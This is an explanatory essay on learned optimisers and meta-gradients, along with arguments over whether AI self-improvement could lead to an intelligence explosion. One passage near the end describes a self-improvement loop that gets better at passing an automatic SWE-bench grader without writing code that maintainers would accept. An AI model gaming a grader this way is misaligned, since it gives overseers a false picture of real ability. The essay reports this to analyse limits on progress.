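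Unlike the one-weight loss, the losses of large networks have many minima, and the rule can affect which one a run finds. Gradient descent can settle in a valley only if *αh* is below 2, since otherwise each step overshoots by at least as much as the last. Suppose a loss has a narrow valley with a curvature of 20 and a wide one with a curvature of 2. The step size must be below 0.1 to settle in the narrow valley and below 1 to settle in the wide one, so a run with a step size of 0.15 can settle only in the wide valley. If that valley is deeper, this rule reaches a lower loss than a rule that gets stuck in the narrow one, however long both run.

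The same effect both helps and harms learned optimisers. *Learn2Hop* (2021) used them to search for low-energy arrangements of atoms. Optimisers trained on one model of the forces between atoms also beat two human-designed methods on a second model. Those trained on the second model found very poor minima on the first.

A learning rule can also affect how well a model does on new data. *Understanding and correcting pathologies in the training of learned optimizers* (2018) compared two learned optimisers. One, trained to reduce the loss on training examples, did so faster than existing methods, but its models performed poorly on new examples. The other, trained to reduce the loss on held-out examples, produced models that trained quickly and generalised well. *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (Huang, Thérien and colleagues, 2026) found that learned optimisers overfitted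 on image tasks under conditions that suited AdamW, a standard human-designed optimiser. The learned optimisers needed training images with stronger random distortions, which made AdamW's results worse.

Even the choice between two human-designed optimisers affects the trained model. *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* (2026) compared AdamW with Muon, a newer optimiser, on language models with 1.2 billion weights. Models that had received more Muon updates in the first stage of training tended to need a larger step size when AdamW was used for most of the second stage. The two optimisers therefore produce weights that differ in a way that affects later training, though this does not show that either set of weights is better.

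The learning rule may matter most when a learner gathers its own data. A game-playing agent that never opens a certain door collects no data about the room behind it, and more training on its existing data won't help. A rule that makes the agent explore more could lead it to a strategy it would otherwise never find. A better rule can therefore improve the best performance the agent can reach, as well as how fast it learns.

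### Why meta-gradients explode

Training takes many steps, and the meta-gradient has to account for the effect of *φ* in all of them. In the one-weight example, the meta-gradient after *T* steps is

−*Th*²(1 − *αh*)^(2*T*−1)*θ*²

The table shows its value at *h* = 2 and *θ* = 1 for one step size that is too small and one that is too large.

| Training steps | *α* = 0.1 | *α* = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
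| 1 | −3.2 | 4.8 |
| 10 | −0.58 | 1,280 |
| 50 | −0.00000005 | 1.4 × 10¹⁰ |

With *α* = 1.1, each step overshoots the minimum and lands 1.2 times as far away on the other side. The meta-gradient has the right sign, since a smaller step size would help, but its magnitude is no guide to how far *α* should move. Multiplying it by 0.01 would move *α* by about 140 million. Multiplying it by 10⁻¹¹ would move *α* to a reasonable 0.96, but the meta-gradient there is so small that the next adjustment would be less than a trillionth, so no single multiplier works at both values of *α*.

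In a model with many weights, the factor 1 − *αh* is replaced by a matrix called the Jacobian, which describes how each weight before a step affects each weight after it. *Gradients are Not All You Need* (Metz, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) traced exploding gradients in robotics, molecular simulation and learned optimisers to long products of these matrices. If the matrices keep stretching some direction, the product grows exponentially with the number of steps, and if they shrink every direction, it shrinks towards zero. When a learned optimiser trained small image classifiers, the variance of its meta-gradient grew modestly with the length of the run for some values of *φ* and exponentially for others.

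In the one-weight example, the loss explodes along with the meta-gradient, so anyone watching the run would notice and reduce the step size. In a chaotic system, the loss can stay within bounds while its gradient explodes. *Greedy dynamical meta-learning* (Yom, 2026) gives an example in which a formula with two settings, *p* and *q*, moves a point between −1 and 1. With *p* = 0.2 and *q* = 0.3, every step multiplies small differences in position by between 1.25 and 5, so after a few dozen steps the point could be almost anywhere. Yet its long-run average position is (*p* − *q*) / (2*p* + 2*q*), here −0.1, which changes smoothly with both settings. If the derivative of this average is estimated by backpropagation, the standard method of calculating gradients backwards through every step, the estimate grows without limit. An estimate from repeated trials with slightly different settings slowly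 converges on the correct value.

A separate obstacle is that the computation and memory for full backpropagation grow in proportion to the number of steps, according to *Low-Variance Gradient Estimation in Unrolled Computation Graphs with ES-Single* (2023). Storing only some of the intermediate states and recomputing the others makes memory grow roughly with the square root of the number of steps instead. For 10,000 steps, a program would then store about 100 states but do extra computation.

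### Short windows and random trials

Truncation cuts a run into short windows and calculates gradients only within each one. This prevents the long products, but the gradients then miss effects that take longer than a window to appear. Metz and colleagues showed the problem in a simulated four-legged robot that had to learn to move over 400 steps. With the full gradient, it never learned a useful gait, even after an extensive search over training settings. With very short windows, it learned to lunge forward a little and stay on its feet. It learned to walk only with window lengths in a narrow range between these extremes. They also tried gradient clipping, which limits the size of each gradient, and found no setting that worked.

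Truncation biases learning rules towards settings that reduce the loss quickly. Gradient noise makes the weights jitter, which adds a lot to the loss in steep directions. Reducing the step size removes this jitter almost at once, but it also nearly stops progress in shallow directions. If a direction has a curvature of 0.1, a step size of 0.1 halves the distance to the minimum in about 69 steps, while a step size of 0.001 takes about 6,900. A short window captures the immediate benefit but misses most of the later harm. *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* (2018) found that short-horizon meta-optimisation reduced the step size too fast in real networks and harmed long-run performance. It also proved, for a simple model, that the bias disappears if there is no noise or if all directions are equally steep. Larger batches and better-scaled updates may therefore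 reduce the bias.

Evolution strategies avoid backpropagation through the run altogether. The program adds a small random change *ε* to the rule's settings, trains once with *φ* + *ε* and once with *φ* − *ε*, and compares the final losses:

estimate = *ε* × [*L*(*φ* + *ε*) − *L*(*φ* − *ε*)] / (2*σ*²)

where *σ* is the typical size of the changes. It then averages the estimate over many random changes. Since only the losses enter the formula, the estimate can't explode while they stay moderate. It is biased in a different way, because it gives the gradient of a blurred loss, averaged over nearby settings. If a very good setting works only within a narrow range, the blur can hide it.

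The bigger drawback is that random steps become less effective as the number of settings grows, because most random directions have little to do with the useful one. Yom estimates that the best improvement from one random step shrinks in proportion to 1/*d*, where *d* is the number of settings, and that with noisy measurements the number of trials needed to estimate the gradient grows as *d*². Going from 100 settings to 10,000 would make each improvement 100 times smaller and require 10,000 times as many trials. This helps explain why learned optimisers are usually tiny networks.

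Recent work often combines truncation with random perturbation of the optimiser's parameters. Persistent evolution strategies measure the loss over short windows but keep a running total of the perturbations from earlier windows. This removes the bias from truncation, leaving only the smoothing of the loss caused by the perturbations. Much of the research on "gradient-based" meta-optimisation therefore estimates its gradients by trying random perturbations and measuring the loss.

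### A reinforcement-learning rule that no one wrote

The strongest demonstration of meta-gradients so far comes from Google DeepMind. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) published a reinforcement-learning rule in *Nature* that a program had discovered from the experience of many agents. Here *φ* is the weights of a "meta-network", which takes an agent's predictions and rewards and outputs the loss that the agent should minimise. At first these weights are random, so the rule is too. Discovery repeats the following steps:

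1. A large population of agents acts in many different environments, and each agent learns by the current rule.
2. The program measures how well the agents perform.
3. It calculates the meta-gradient, which gives the change to the meta-network that would have made them perform better.
4. It adjusts the meta-network, and the agents continue with the new rule.

In conventional reinforcement learning, people decide what an agent should predict, such as its total future reward. The agents here also make predictions whose meaning nobody specified, and the process had to find useful ones by itself. Some of these identified upcoming events, such as large rewards or changes in how random the agent's behaviour would be.

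One version of the rule, Disco57, was discovered using a standard set of Atari games and also worked in two collections of environments not used in its discovery. A second version, Disco103, was discovered using both the Atari games and those collections. The rules matched or beat the best existing methods on several difficult benchmarks, and they worked for agents with many more weights and more training data than those used in discovery. The results improved with the number, variety and difficulty of the environments.

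This is good evidence that gradients can find a learning rule at least as good as those experts have designed over decades. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* had earlier learned a complete update rule, and Kirsch notes that the rule generalised from toy problems to Atari games. Yom's conclusion that gradients are unfit to produce learning systems is therefore too strong, although long runs remain difficult.

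The loop is not recursive, however, because a better rule produced better players but not a better way of discovering rules. The agents play games and do not design the next meta-network. The procedure that improves the rule stayed the same throughout, as did backpropagation inside each agent, and people built the environments.

### Optimisers that train optimisers

A learned optimiser is itself a neural network that needs training, and a learned optimiser can do that training. *Tasks, stability, architecture, and compute* (2020) used an already trained learned optimiser to train new ones. *Training Learned Optimizers with Randomly Initialized Learned Optimizers* (Metz, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) removed the human-designed optimiser from every part of the process.

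The experiment started with ten learned optimisers with random weights, which were used to train one another. About every three hours of training, the system compared two of them on 100 tasks and kept the better one, along with the optimiser that had been training it. Sometimes it also assigned a different trainer or changed the window length. At first, training either diverged or made little progress because none of the optimisers worked. After several days some had become useful, and the population improved faster because better optimisers were training it. By the end, the learned optimisers outperformed Adam, AdamW's close relative, even when Adam had a separately tuned step size for every task.

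This is recursive self-improvement in which gradients change the improver, and it did accelerate. But it started from optimisers that hardly worked, where almost any progress helps a great deal, so it does not show that a good optimiser would keep finding better ones at an increasing rate. The comparison with Adam also used tasks from the same family as the training tasks. The experiment ran for ten days on a cluster with 500,000 processor cores, or up to 120 million core-hours. People still wrote the rules that determined which optimisers survived.

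Later work has mostly left the loop open again. Huang and colleagues trained their learned optimisers with AdamW, which people designed.

### Networks that change their own weights

A self-referential network has no separate optimiser because its outputs include changes to its own weights. However, a layer that connects 1,000 inputs to 1,000 outputs has a million weights but produces only 1,000 numbers, so it can't specify every weight separately. *Eliminating Meta Optimization Through Self-Referential Meta Learning* (Kirsch and Schmidhuber, 2022) proves that such a network has to reuse some of its numbers. In the paper's design, the network generates two lists of numbers and multiplies every entry of one by every entry of the other, so two lists of 1,000 entries give a million weight changes. The network also sets the step size. Because it changes the weights that generate later changes,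 it can alter how it learns.

Something still has to favour good changes over bad ones. Kirsch and Schmidhuber keep a collection of earlier versions of the network and give more running time to those that earn more reward. They tested this on small problems:

- Choosing between two slot machines, only one of which paid out, took about 40 rounds of self-modification and selection. Adding random noise to the weights and keeping the best version worked just as well.
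- On a task of balancing a pole on a cart, the self-modifying network improved faster than that simple method, which suggests that selection had also favoured better ways of changing. The network learned to balance the pole for about 100 steps.
- When the two slot machines swapped roles at random times, the network learned to switch, provided that it received the reward as an input.

Kirsch and Schmidhuber describe these tests as minimal. They leave open whether their selection scheme, which a person designed, is a simple meta-optimiser.

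Their theoretical result matters more for the dispute about frozen models. They prove that a network with fixed weights and enough memory can imitate any self-referential network by storing that network's changing weights in memory and doing the same calculations. Language models do something related when they learn from examples in their prompt. Letting a network rewrite its own weights therefore doesn't make any new behaviour possible in principle, though it may make some behaviours much easier to find or reduce the computation they need.

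Yom's proposal is meant to avoid exploding gradients and the many trials that random search needs. The agent's weights change by a random process that depends on the agent's own state, and an inner loop keeps the versions that later perform best. In the long run, this should favour agents whose random changes tend to be useful, and searching among useful changes takes far fewer trials. An outer loop tunes only two numbers, which set how long agents change before selection and how much testing is done.

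The proposal usefully notes that, in any loop that selects improvers, better learning ability shows up in performance only after a delay, and by then the agent may have changed again and lost it. In a toy simulation, ability peaked at about time 0.25, while differences in performance were clearest at about time 1. A loop that copied the winner as it was at time 1 would therefore copy a worse learner than the earlier version that had earned the win. Yom's solution is to wait for the test results but copy the earlier version. The paper contains no trained agent, and its argument that the random changes would become useful is untested.

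### Learned optimisers on large models

A learned rule would matter most in training large language models, where small savings are worth a lot. For years, learned optimisers failed there. VeLO, the most ambitious of them, took 4,000 months of training on a TPU (Google's machine-learning chip), about ten times the compute used for GPT-3. *Celo2* (Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky, 2026) reports that VeLO did not generalise to models with more than 600 million weights.

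Celo2 took 4.5 GPU-hours to train on classifying images of 8 by 8 pixels. It then trained a language model with 1.3 billion weights, a task about a million times larger, and outperformed both AdamW and VeLO. Moudgil and colleagues got this result by having the network learn to set only the direction of each update. A fixed formula sets the size, and people still choose the overall step size.

Human design may account for much of Celo2's success. Celo2 uses the same step as Muon to adjust each matrix of weight changes so that no direction dominates. One version of Celo2 differs from Muon only in the input to this step, which is the learned network's output in Celo2 and a running average of gradients in Muon. On a language model with 124 million weights, the final loss was 3.3559 for Celo2 and 3.3564 for Muon, so the learned network did hardly better than a simple average. Celo2 also uses more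 memory than Adam and, on some tasks, takes more time.

In July 2026, Huang and colleagues reported a better way to train such optimisers. Practice runs normally start from a fresh random model, so a learned optimiser gets too little practice at the later stages of training, where it tends to fail. Their method starts most practice runs from a state saved when an earlier run reached its lowest loss. At first the learned optimiser also imitates a human-designed one, either Adam or Muon. The method then gradually shifts the reward from imitation to results, so that the learned optimiser can outperform the one it imitated.

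Training took less than seven hours on an H100 GPU. The table gives the accuracy of two image-recognition networks on ImageNet, a standard benchmark, after training with each optimiser.

| Optimiser | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 75.8% | 74.0% |
| Simple learned optimiser, usual training | 65.3% | 32.1% |
| Simple learned optimiser, new training | 74.1% | 75.2% |
| Celo2, usual training | 75.8% | 75.9% |
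| Celo2, new training | 76.1% | 76.4% |

The retrained Celo2 beat both AdamW and Muon on language models with 30 million and 124 million weights. On a model with 1.3 billion weights, it still beat AdamW, but Muon had the lowest loss. Huang and colleagues had used test runs at the two smaller sizes to choose parts of their method, which may have given it an advantage there. They acknowledge that their optimisers generalise less well across model sizes than strong human-designed ones, and expect that training them on larger tasks will help.

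Learned rules now take little compute to train and are competitive at moderate scale. But their lead over the best human-designed rule disappeared at the largest size tested, 1.3 billion weights, which is far below the size of leading models. These results do not yet suggest a large jump in what training can achieve.

### Code edits and meta-gradients compared

An agent can also improve a learning rule by editing its code, for example by adding a running average of gradients to the formula. In *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) noted a severe lack of comparisons between such methods. They compared language models that propose code with evolutionary search over neural networks, looking at performance, readability, the amount of experience needed and training time. The table compares code edits with the two ways of obtaining a meta-gradient.

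| | Code edits by an agent | Meta-gradient by backpropagation | Meta-gradient by random trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information from one trial | A score, and logs that the agent can read | A derivative for every setting | The effect of one random combination of changes |
| Settings it can adjust | Usually a few at a time | Very many | Many only at great cost |
| Cost of one trial | A training run and the agent's own computation | A training run and a pass back through it | Two training runs, or two short windows |
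| New components | Yes | No, only settings that already exist | No, only settings that already exist |
| Readable by people | Usually | Often not | Often not |

Meta-gradients have a large advantage when there are many settings to adjust. An agent that estimated the derivatives for 1,000 settings by changing them one at a time would need 1,001 training runs, while backpropagation needs one run and a pass back through it. But a derivative describes only the effect of small changes near the current rule, and it may be useless if the run is long and chaotic. An agent can also learn from more than a trial's score. If it sees in the logs that the loss jumped when the type of data changed, it can work out a cause and write a safeguard against it.

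Code edits can add components that the current learning rule lacks, such as a memory of past gradients or a separate rule for one kind of layer. A meta-gradient can strengthen or weaken such a component once it exists, but can't add it, because there is no derivative with respect to a component that isn't in the rule. The same applies to switching from one network architecture to another.

Running many trials on the largest models is impractical with either method. *Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms* (2020) averaged 32 complete training runs for every update to its learned optimisers. If each run took three months, a single update would take eight years with the runs done one after another. Researchers therefore have to improve learning rules on small models and hope that the gains carry over to large ones.

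People can usually read a code edit and see what it does, though thousands of edits by agents would be hard to follow. A learned optimiser is a list of numbers that researchers have to reverse-engineer. Kirsch and Schmidhuber warn that when the learning algorithm is itself learned, it becomes harder to interpret and to monitor for biases picked up from data. With a human-written rule, developers at least know how a model learns, even if they don't fully understand what it has learned.

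### Joining the two at the largest scale

An obvious step is to combine the methods, since their strengths are complementary. An agent would write the form of the learning rule and choose the practice tasks, and meta-gradients would set the rule's numerical values. The agent could then study where the rule fails, change its form and repeat the process. It could also rewrite the method for estimating meta-gradients, so that the system would be improving part of its own improvement process.

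Human researchers would then no longer have to think of better rules themselves, and the gains from successive rules would multiply. Suppose a new rule reaches the same loss with 20% less compute, which is equivalent to having 25% more. Ten such improvements in a row would be equivalent to 9.3 times the compute. If each gain were instead half the one before (25%, 12.5%, 6.25% and so on), the total would never exceed about 1.6 times, however many rules the loop found. The effect on the overall pace of progress depends on which pattern is closer to the truth, and there isn't yet enough evidence to tell.

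A better rule could extract more from each example, and in reinforcement learning it could guide an agent to more useful experience, but it would still need data because it could not supply the result of an experiment that nobody has run. It also would not correct a faulty objective, since meta-gradients depend on the verifier too. The 2018 optimiser that excelled on its training examples and failed on new ones is a small instance of this problem. Compute would still limit the loop, because the final test of a rule for large models is to train a large model with it.

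The clearest sign that this kind of improvement had begun to matter would be a leading laboratory training its best model with a learned rule because that rule had beaten a well-tuned human-designed one at full size. The advantage would need to hold or grow as models get larger, whereas in the 2026 results it shrinks. If the learned rule still gave a lower loss after both training curves had flattened, it would be improving the final result as well as the speed of training. Testing for recursion would require having an old and a new learned optimiser each train a successor optimiser on equal terms. The loop would be recursive if the new one produced the better successor, and that successor then repeated the gain by a similar or larger margin.

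## The argument from situated and specialised intelligence

A loop with an excellent learning rule still needs something to learn from. In a 2017 essay, François Chollet, who created the Keras software library for building neural networks, argued that this dependence makes an intelligence explosion implausible. His argument does not mention frozen weights, so if it is right, it applies equally to a system that retrains itself every night. It has five premises:

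1. Intelligence is always specialised to some class of problems, so there is no general intelligence.
2. A mind works only as part of a body, an environment and a culture, so improving the brain alone achieves little.
3. Most human problem-solving ability lies outside the brain, in civilisation's tools and knowledge.
4. Individuals do not design minds greater than their own. Civilisation may do so, but a single AI will not.
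5. Systems that already improve themselves, including science, progress roughly linearly because bottlenecks appear.

Chollet concluded that AI will join a process of self-improvement that has gone on for thousands of years, and will not change its character. Eliezer Yudkowsky coined the term "seed AI" for a first AI that designs better ones. His *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quotes Chollet's essay at length and answers it point by point. The computer scientist Boaz Barak, in *On the impossibility of intelligence explosion* (2017), agreed with some of Chollet's essay but not with its conclusion.

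### No free lunch

Chollet based his claim that there is no general intelligence partly on the no-free-lunch theorem, according to which no problem-solving method beats random guessing on average over all possible problems. Suppose a program sees two coin flips and has to predict the third. There are eight possible sequences of three flips. For each opening pair, one sequence continues with heads and one with tails, so any prediction rule, such as "repeat the last flip" or "always say heads", is right in exactly four of the eight.

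This average gives all eight sequences the same weight, which is an assumption about the world. If it held for longer sequences too, a thousand heads in a row would not help predict the next flip. If instead each coin has a fixed bias, and every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely, then HHH and TTT each have a probability of 1/4, and each of the six mixed sequences has a probability of 1/12. "Repeat the last flip" is right for HHH, TTT, HTT and THH, so its score rises to 1/4 + 1/4 + 1/12 + 1/12, or 67%.

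Yudkowsky makes the same point with Laplace's rule of succession, which suits coins like these. After *M* heads and *N* tails, the rule gives a probability of (*M* + 1) / (*M* + *N* + 2) that the next flip is heads. That is 5/6 after four heads, and about 2/3 after 150 heads and 75 tails. A program that always gives heads a probability of 0.73 does slightly better on a coin with exactly that bias, but it can't adjust to a coin with a different bias. Laplace's rule misses patterns such as heads, tails, tails, heads, tails, tails, which a person soon notices. A person is therefore a more general predictor than Laplace's rule in our world, where patterns are common. The theorem does not rule out a machine that is more general still.

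However, generality may not be a single scale. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* defines general intelligence as the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments, and argues that no single number can capture it. On this view, an extremely capable system can still fail at something obvious, and an excellent score on one kind of test does not prove broad ability. A modest version of Chollet's premise therefore still holds, namely that a loop can raise one score without raising the others.

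### A human brain in an octopus

Chollet argued that a mind depends on its body, and imagined a newborn human brain in the body of an octopus. The brain is built for hands that grab and eyes on a moving head, so it might not survive more than a few days. He also pointed to children who grow up without human contact and never acquire language. He argued that tuning only the brain would not increase intelligence, just as speeding up only the conveyor belt would not increase a factory's output.

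Yudkowsky replies that the octopus case may show only that the brain's movement system is specialised. People could probably learn to steer an octopus-like robot from a console, much as they learn to fly aeroplanes. Children need human company because evolution could rely on it being there, but that does not mean an engineer would have to design a mind with the same need. His main objection is that a mind needs some experience of a new situation but may not need much. If an AI can master an octopus body in three days, needing that experience hardly slows it down.

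As evidence, he cites AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that surpassed all human knowledge of Go after three days of playing against itself, without studying any human games. But a short program can simulate Go perfectly and determine who has won, so AlphaGo Zero's whole environment fit inside the computer. Nobody can write such a program for running a hospital. The example therefore supports Chollet's claim that a mind needs a situation to learn from, but it also shows that in some fields a computer can supply one very quickly.

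### What very clever people achieve

Chollet argued that if intelligence were decisive, people with exceptionally high IQs would solve seemingly unsolvable problems and gain extraordinary control over their circumstances, which he said they don't. Barak partly agrees, citing William James Sidis, a famous child prodigy who achieved little as an adult. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Yudkowsky quotes, replied with von Neumann, Newton and Einstein as counterexamples.

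Individual examples settle little, and Chollet's claim that high-IQ people do not achieve *proportionally* more is hard to test because IQ is not a proportional scale. It ranks people against each other, with the average set at 100 and one standard deviation at 15 points, so someone with an IQ of 150 is not one and a half times as intelligent as someone with an IQ of 100. Comparing rates of achievement would be fairer. About one person in 740 has an IQ of 145 or more. If this group made 5% of all major discoveries, its members would make them at 37 times the average rate, yet nearly all of them would still lead ordinary lives. Intelligence could therefore have a large effect on achievement even though most gifted people lead ordinary lives.

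Even if IQ made no difference among people, this would be weak evidence about machines, because no human brain is 100 times larger than another or runs 10,000 times faster. Yudkowsky adds that if a new ability needed ten genetic parts, each present in half the population, only about one person in a thousand would have all ten, so evolution would have little chance to favour it. People therefore share nearly all their mental machinery. Inferring the limits of machines from differences among people would be like inferring that people can't build rockets because the cleverest chimpanzees don't.

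Barak points out that faster progress does not require genius, since a simulated population of average people would speed up science if it were larger and ran faster than the real one. A company can also run as many copies of a trained AI system as its computers allow, which was never possible with a human genius like von Neumann.

### Civilisation outside the brain

Chollet argues that people solve problems mainly with language, mathematics, books, computers and the internet, and that their brains are modules in this larger system. He wrote that brains "were never a significant bottleneck in the AI-design process". The experiments with frozen models partly support him, since the Darwin Gödel Machine made large gains through better tools and control code alone. But the model still mattered a great deal, because the finished scaffold worked much better with some models than with others.

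Yudkowsky tests the claim by imagining AI researchers whose brains run 1,000 times faster, but who can't run new physics or biology experiments and whose computers are no faster than before. He guesses that progress might speed up 50-fold, because the researchers would switch to smaller experiments. If the computers were 1,000 times faster instead, and the researchers ordinary, he guesses that progress might speed up at most fivefold. If brains were no bottleneck at all, the faster researchers would bring almost no benefit.

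Language models have also changed the situation Chollet described in 2017. They train on a large share of what people have written, so a new model starts with much of the knowledge that Chollet located outside the brain. This training helps less with skills nobody has written down and discoveries nobody has made yet.

Chollet argues that no AI will design a better one by itself, because countless people built today's technology over a very long time and no individual could have done it. Yudkowsky replies that this argument also requires that no single agent can get much further on a problem once civilisation has put a lot of effort into it. Deep Blue refuted this premise for chess. One person can also beat a crowd, as when Garry Kasparov won a game against thousands of players who coordinated their moves online, led by four chess masters.

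Chess is a poor model for AI research, though, because a research idea may take weeks of computing to test. Chollet is right that building AI is collective work, but AI systems can work collectively too. A laboratory can run thousands of copies of a model alongside its human researchers, and Good's feedback loop can include all of them. The whole group might get steadily better at designing the next AI even if no single AI could design it alone.

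### Is scientific progress linear?

Chollet's main evidence that self-improving systems don't improve explosively is the history of science, which he discusses in AI Podcast Clips' *François Chollet*, part of an interview with Lex Fridman. Science improves itself because discoveries lead to better instruments and computers, which lead to more discoveries. The numbers of researchers and papers have grown exponentially, but Chollet argues that these measure what science consumes. For a measure of what it produces, he cites work by Michael Nielsen, who asked experts to rate the significance of major discoveries over the past 100 to 150 years. If science were accelerating, the total significance per decade should rise, but the graphs are flat in physics, biology and medicine.

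Chollet attributes this to friction that grows with progress. The easy discoveries come first, new researchers have more to learn, larger communities spend more time coordinating, and the remaining experiments need more expensive equipment, so removing one bottleneck leaves others to slow progress.

Barak, by contrast, thinks science has been accelerating because it produces its own tools. Physicists use computer simulations, for example, and engineers use quantum physics to build computers. Yudkowsky broadly accepts that recent science has been slow, but blames its institutions. He also points out that world GDP has grown exponentially, which Chollet claimed no complex real-world system can do. He thinks the economy kept growing when some input became scarce because people deliberately found ways around the bottleneck.

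These claims conflict less than they seem to, because they rely on different measures. If computing power per dollar doubles every two years, calculations per dollar grow exponentially, but the number of doublings grows linearly. Experts who considered every doubling equally significant would produce a flat graph like Nielsen's. GDP is no better as a measure of problem-solving ability, since it also rises when there are more workers and machines.

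If each advance takes more research than the last, progress can still be linear, speed up or slow down, depending on how much each advance raises the research capacity of AI systems. Suppose the first advance takes 12 months and each later one takes twice as much research as the one before. If each advance also doubles the research that AI systems can do in a month, every advance takes 12 months. If it triples that capacity, the advances take 12, 8, 5.3 months and so on, and progress accelerates. If it raises capacity by only 50%, they take 12, 16, 21.3 months and so on, and progress slows. Economists use growth models to try to estimate which case applies.

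Chollet suggests that investment in science adjusts to maintain the linear progress that people expect. If so, the flat graph partly reflects funding decisions, and a loop that produces its own cheap researchers might behave differently. He calls his view of AI an intuition, "not like a mathematical proof".

The evidence from AI research is also ambiguous. According to Salvaggio, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two, mostly because of help from AI. METR considered this estimate substantially uncertain, and benchmark scores can rise faster than real ability. The computer scientist Narayanan warned in September 2026 that individual researchers have become more productive while collective scientific progress has slowed by most measures. AI may widen this gap if everyone uses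 similar models and their ideas become more alike.

### What Chollet has changed

In the Fridman interview, Chollet called self-improvement "absolutely a real thing" and objected only to the idea that it leads to an explosion. He has since tried to build a self-improving system. The Decoder reports that his laboratory, Ndea, is working on a program that solves new problems by combining abstractions from a library, and adds new ones to it as it goes.

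Chollet discussed this work in Lightcone's *How François Chollet Is Building A New Path To AGI* (March 2026). According to an automatic summary by Summify, his approach prioritises recursive self-improvement over scale and aims to take people out of the improvement loop. According to the same summary, he thinks artificial general intelligence might need fewer than 10,000 lines of code, working on a large knowledge base. This gives a small core program more importance than his 2017 essay did, though most of the knowledge would still be outside that program.

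His view of generality has also shifted. In 2017 he wrote that there is no such thing as general intelligence. He has since developed the ARC benchmarks, which test fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Willison quotes his comment from January 2025 that the first version was the most basic test of this ability he could design. A system that passed it had some fluid intelligence, but could still be far below human level. The third version tests how efficiently a system learns in entirely new environments. Chollet now treats adaptability as something machines can have in different degrees and research can increase. He does not withdraw his argument about bottlenecks in any of these later statements.

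### Loops that specialise

A self-improvement loop tends to specialise in whatever its verifier rewards. The coding agent that evolved on the Polyglot benchmark did only a little better on SWE-bench than the agent it started from, and the robot-arm loop that kept every change got worse on unseen tasks while still improving on its training tasks. But specialisation is incomplete, since the hyperagents' experience with reviewing papers and designing rewards also helped them improve a mathematics grader.

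A coding benchmark can even be a poor guide to coding. Reed (2026) notes in *The Goodhart Singularity* that human maintainers would reject almost half of the SWE-bench solutions that automatic graders accept. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being reliable once people aim for it. A loop that trained on such a benchmark could keep getting better at passing the automatic grader without writing more code that maintainers would accept.

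Within AI research, too, some skills may improve much faster than others. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) expects models to become superhuman at running software across many GPUs within a few years. This would make experiments far easier, but he does not expect it to change the nature of the models.

Weight updates help a system adapt to a new situation, but it needs data from that situation. Suppose an agent has to negotiate with a company's suppliers. It could train on records of 500 negotiations and their outcomes. Without any records, it has no error to measure and therefore no gradient, however good the learning rule. The agent could invent practice negotiations, but its imaginary suppliers would behave as it already expects real ones to, and repeated training on its own output would risk model collapse. To find out what real suppliers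 accept, it has to negotiate with them or learn from someone who has.

### The dispute over real-world data

Reed accepts that AI may soon automate AI research, but he doubts that this will quickly produce superintelligence in other fields. He expects the data for most of those fields to come only from using AI throughout the economy. Forethought, a research organisation, examined whether data bottlenecks would stop an intelligence explosion from accelerating, and concluded that they would only slow it down.

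Reed first argues that models become good at what they practise. They can outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam but can't come close to doing a lawyer's job. Mechanize, a company that builds training environments, describes an engineer spending a week on each environment to fix one observed failure. Forethought agrees that trained networks generalise badly, but expects automated researchers to invent a learning algorithm that needs no more examples than a person does. Learning algorithms carry over to new tasks much better than trained networks do. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but the AlphaZero algorithm can learn either game, and human brains that evolved for hunting can learn string theory.

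This distinction matters, but the examples are selective, because the best-known algorithms are the ones that worked widely. Rules discovered by machines have a mixed record. DeepMind's Disco57 worked in environments that played no part in its discovery, whereas the learned optimisers that beat Muon on small language models did worse than Muon on a larger one. The brain is also an imperfect comparison, because evolution shaped it in the physical world. It is evidence that learning ability can carry over from physical to abstract problems, but a system developed in a data centre would need that ability to carry over from abstract problems to physical ones.

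Reed next argues that even a perfect learner cannot learn from data that don't exist. GitHub contains the code that programmers wrote, but for most other work the internet has only descriptions and advice. Learning from these is like training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. Forethought proposes collecting the missing records. If 1,000 people in each job recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, AI would have more than 300 years of experience of that job.

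Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* reports Reed's doubts about such plans. He expects that even if every employee of the chip manufacturer TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, gathering enough data to begin would take months and the first attempt would fail. Many such delays could add several years. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds training environments for leading AI developers, told Transformer that a shortage of human experts already limits this work.

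Companies might also refuse to share their data. Forethought expects AI developers to offer them a high price, or to train a separate model for each company so that its competitors don't benefit. But it also describes a case in which there may be no stable deal. Three companies supply bread, butter and cheese for sandwiches and earn $1 each. If all three sell their data, the industry's profits rise from $3 to $9, or $3 each if they share equally. If only two sell, profits rise to $5, but the third company is now the scarce supplier and takes $4, so each company does better by holding out while the other two sell.

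Reed does not think that simulations can replace this data. Automated researchers can't tell whether they are getting better at a skill without access to the real task. Forethought's answer is to develop a learning method on some digital tasks and test it on very different ones. For example, a method developed on coding and mathematics might have to learn World of Warcraft, specialised accounting software and government IT systems. If it succeeds, it is probably general enough to learn physical work too, although a few real-world tests would still be necessary.

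Reed also objects to simulation because some information does not exist until people make choices, such as which of two new products they prefer after trying both. No learning algorithm can extract that information from older records. This objection is harder to answer, but human companies face the same uncertainty, so it need not stop an AI system from outperforming them.

#### Proportional and fixed delays

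Forethought concedes that data problems might significantly delay the automation of AI research, and it expects two further slowdowns after that. Current models understand the transformer through millions of human-written explanations and programs, but a technique that AI has just invented would have none. And once AI surpasses the best human experts, it can no longer improve its training data by copying them.

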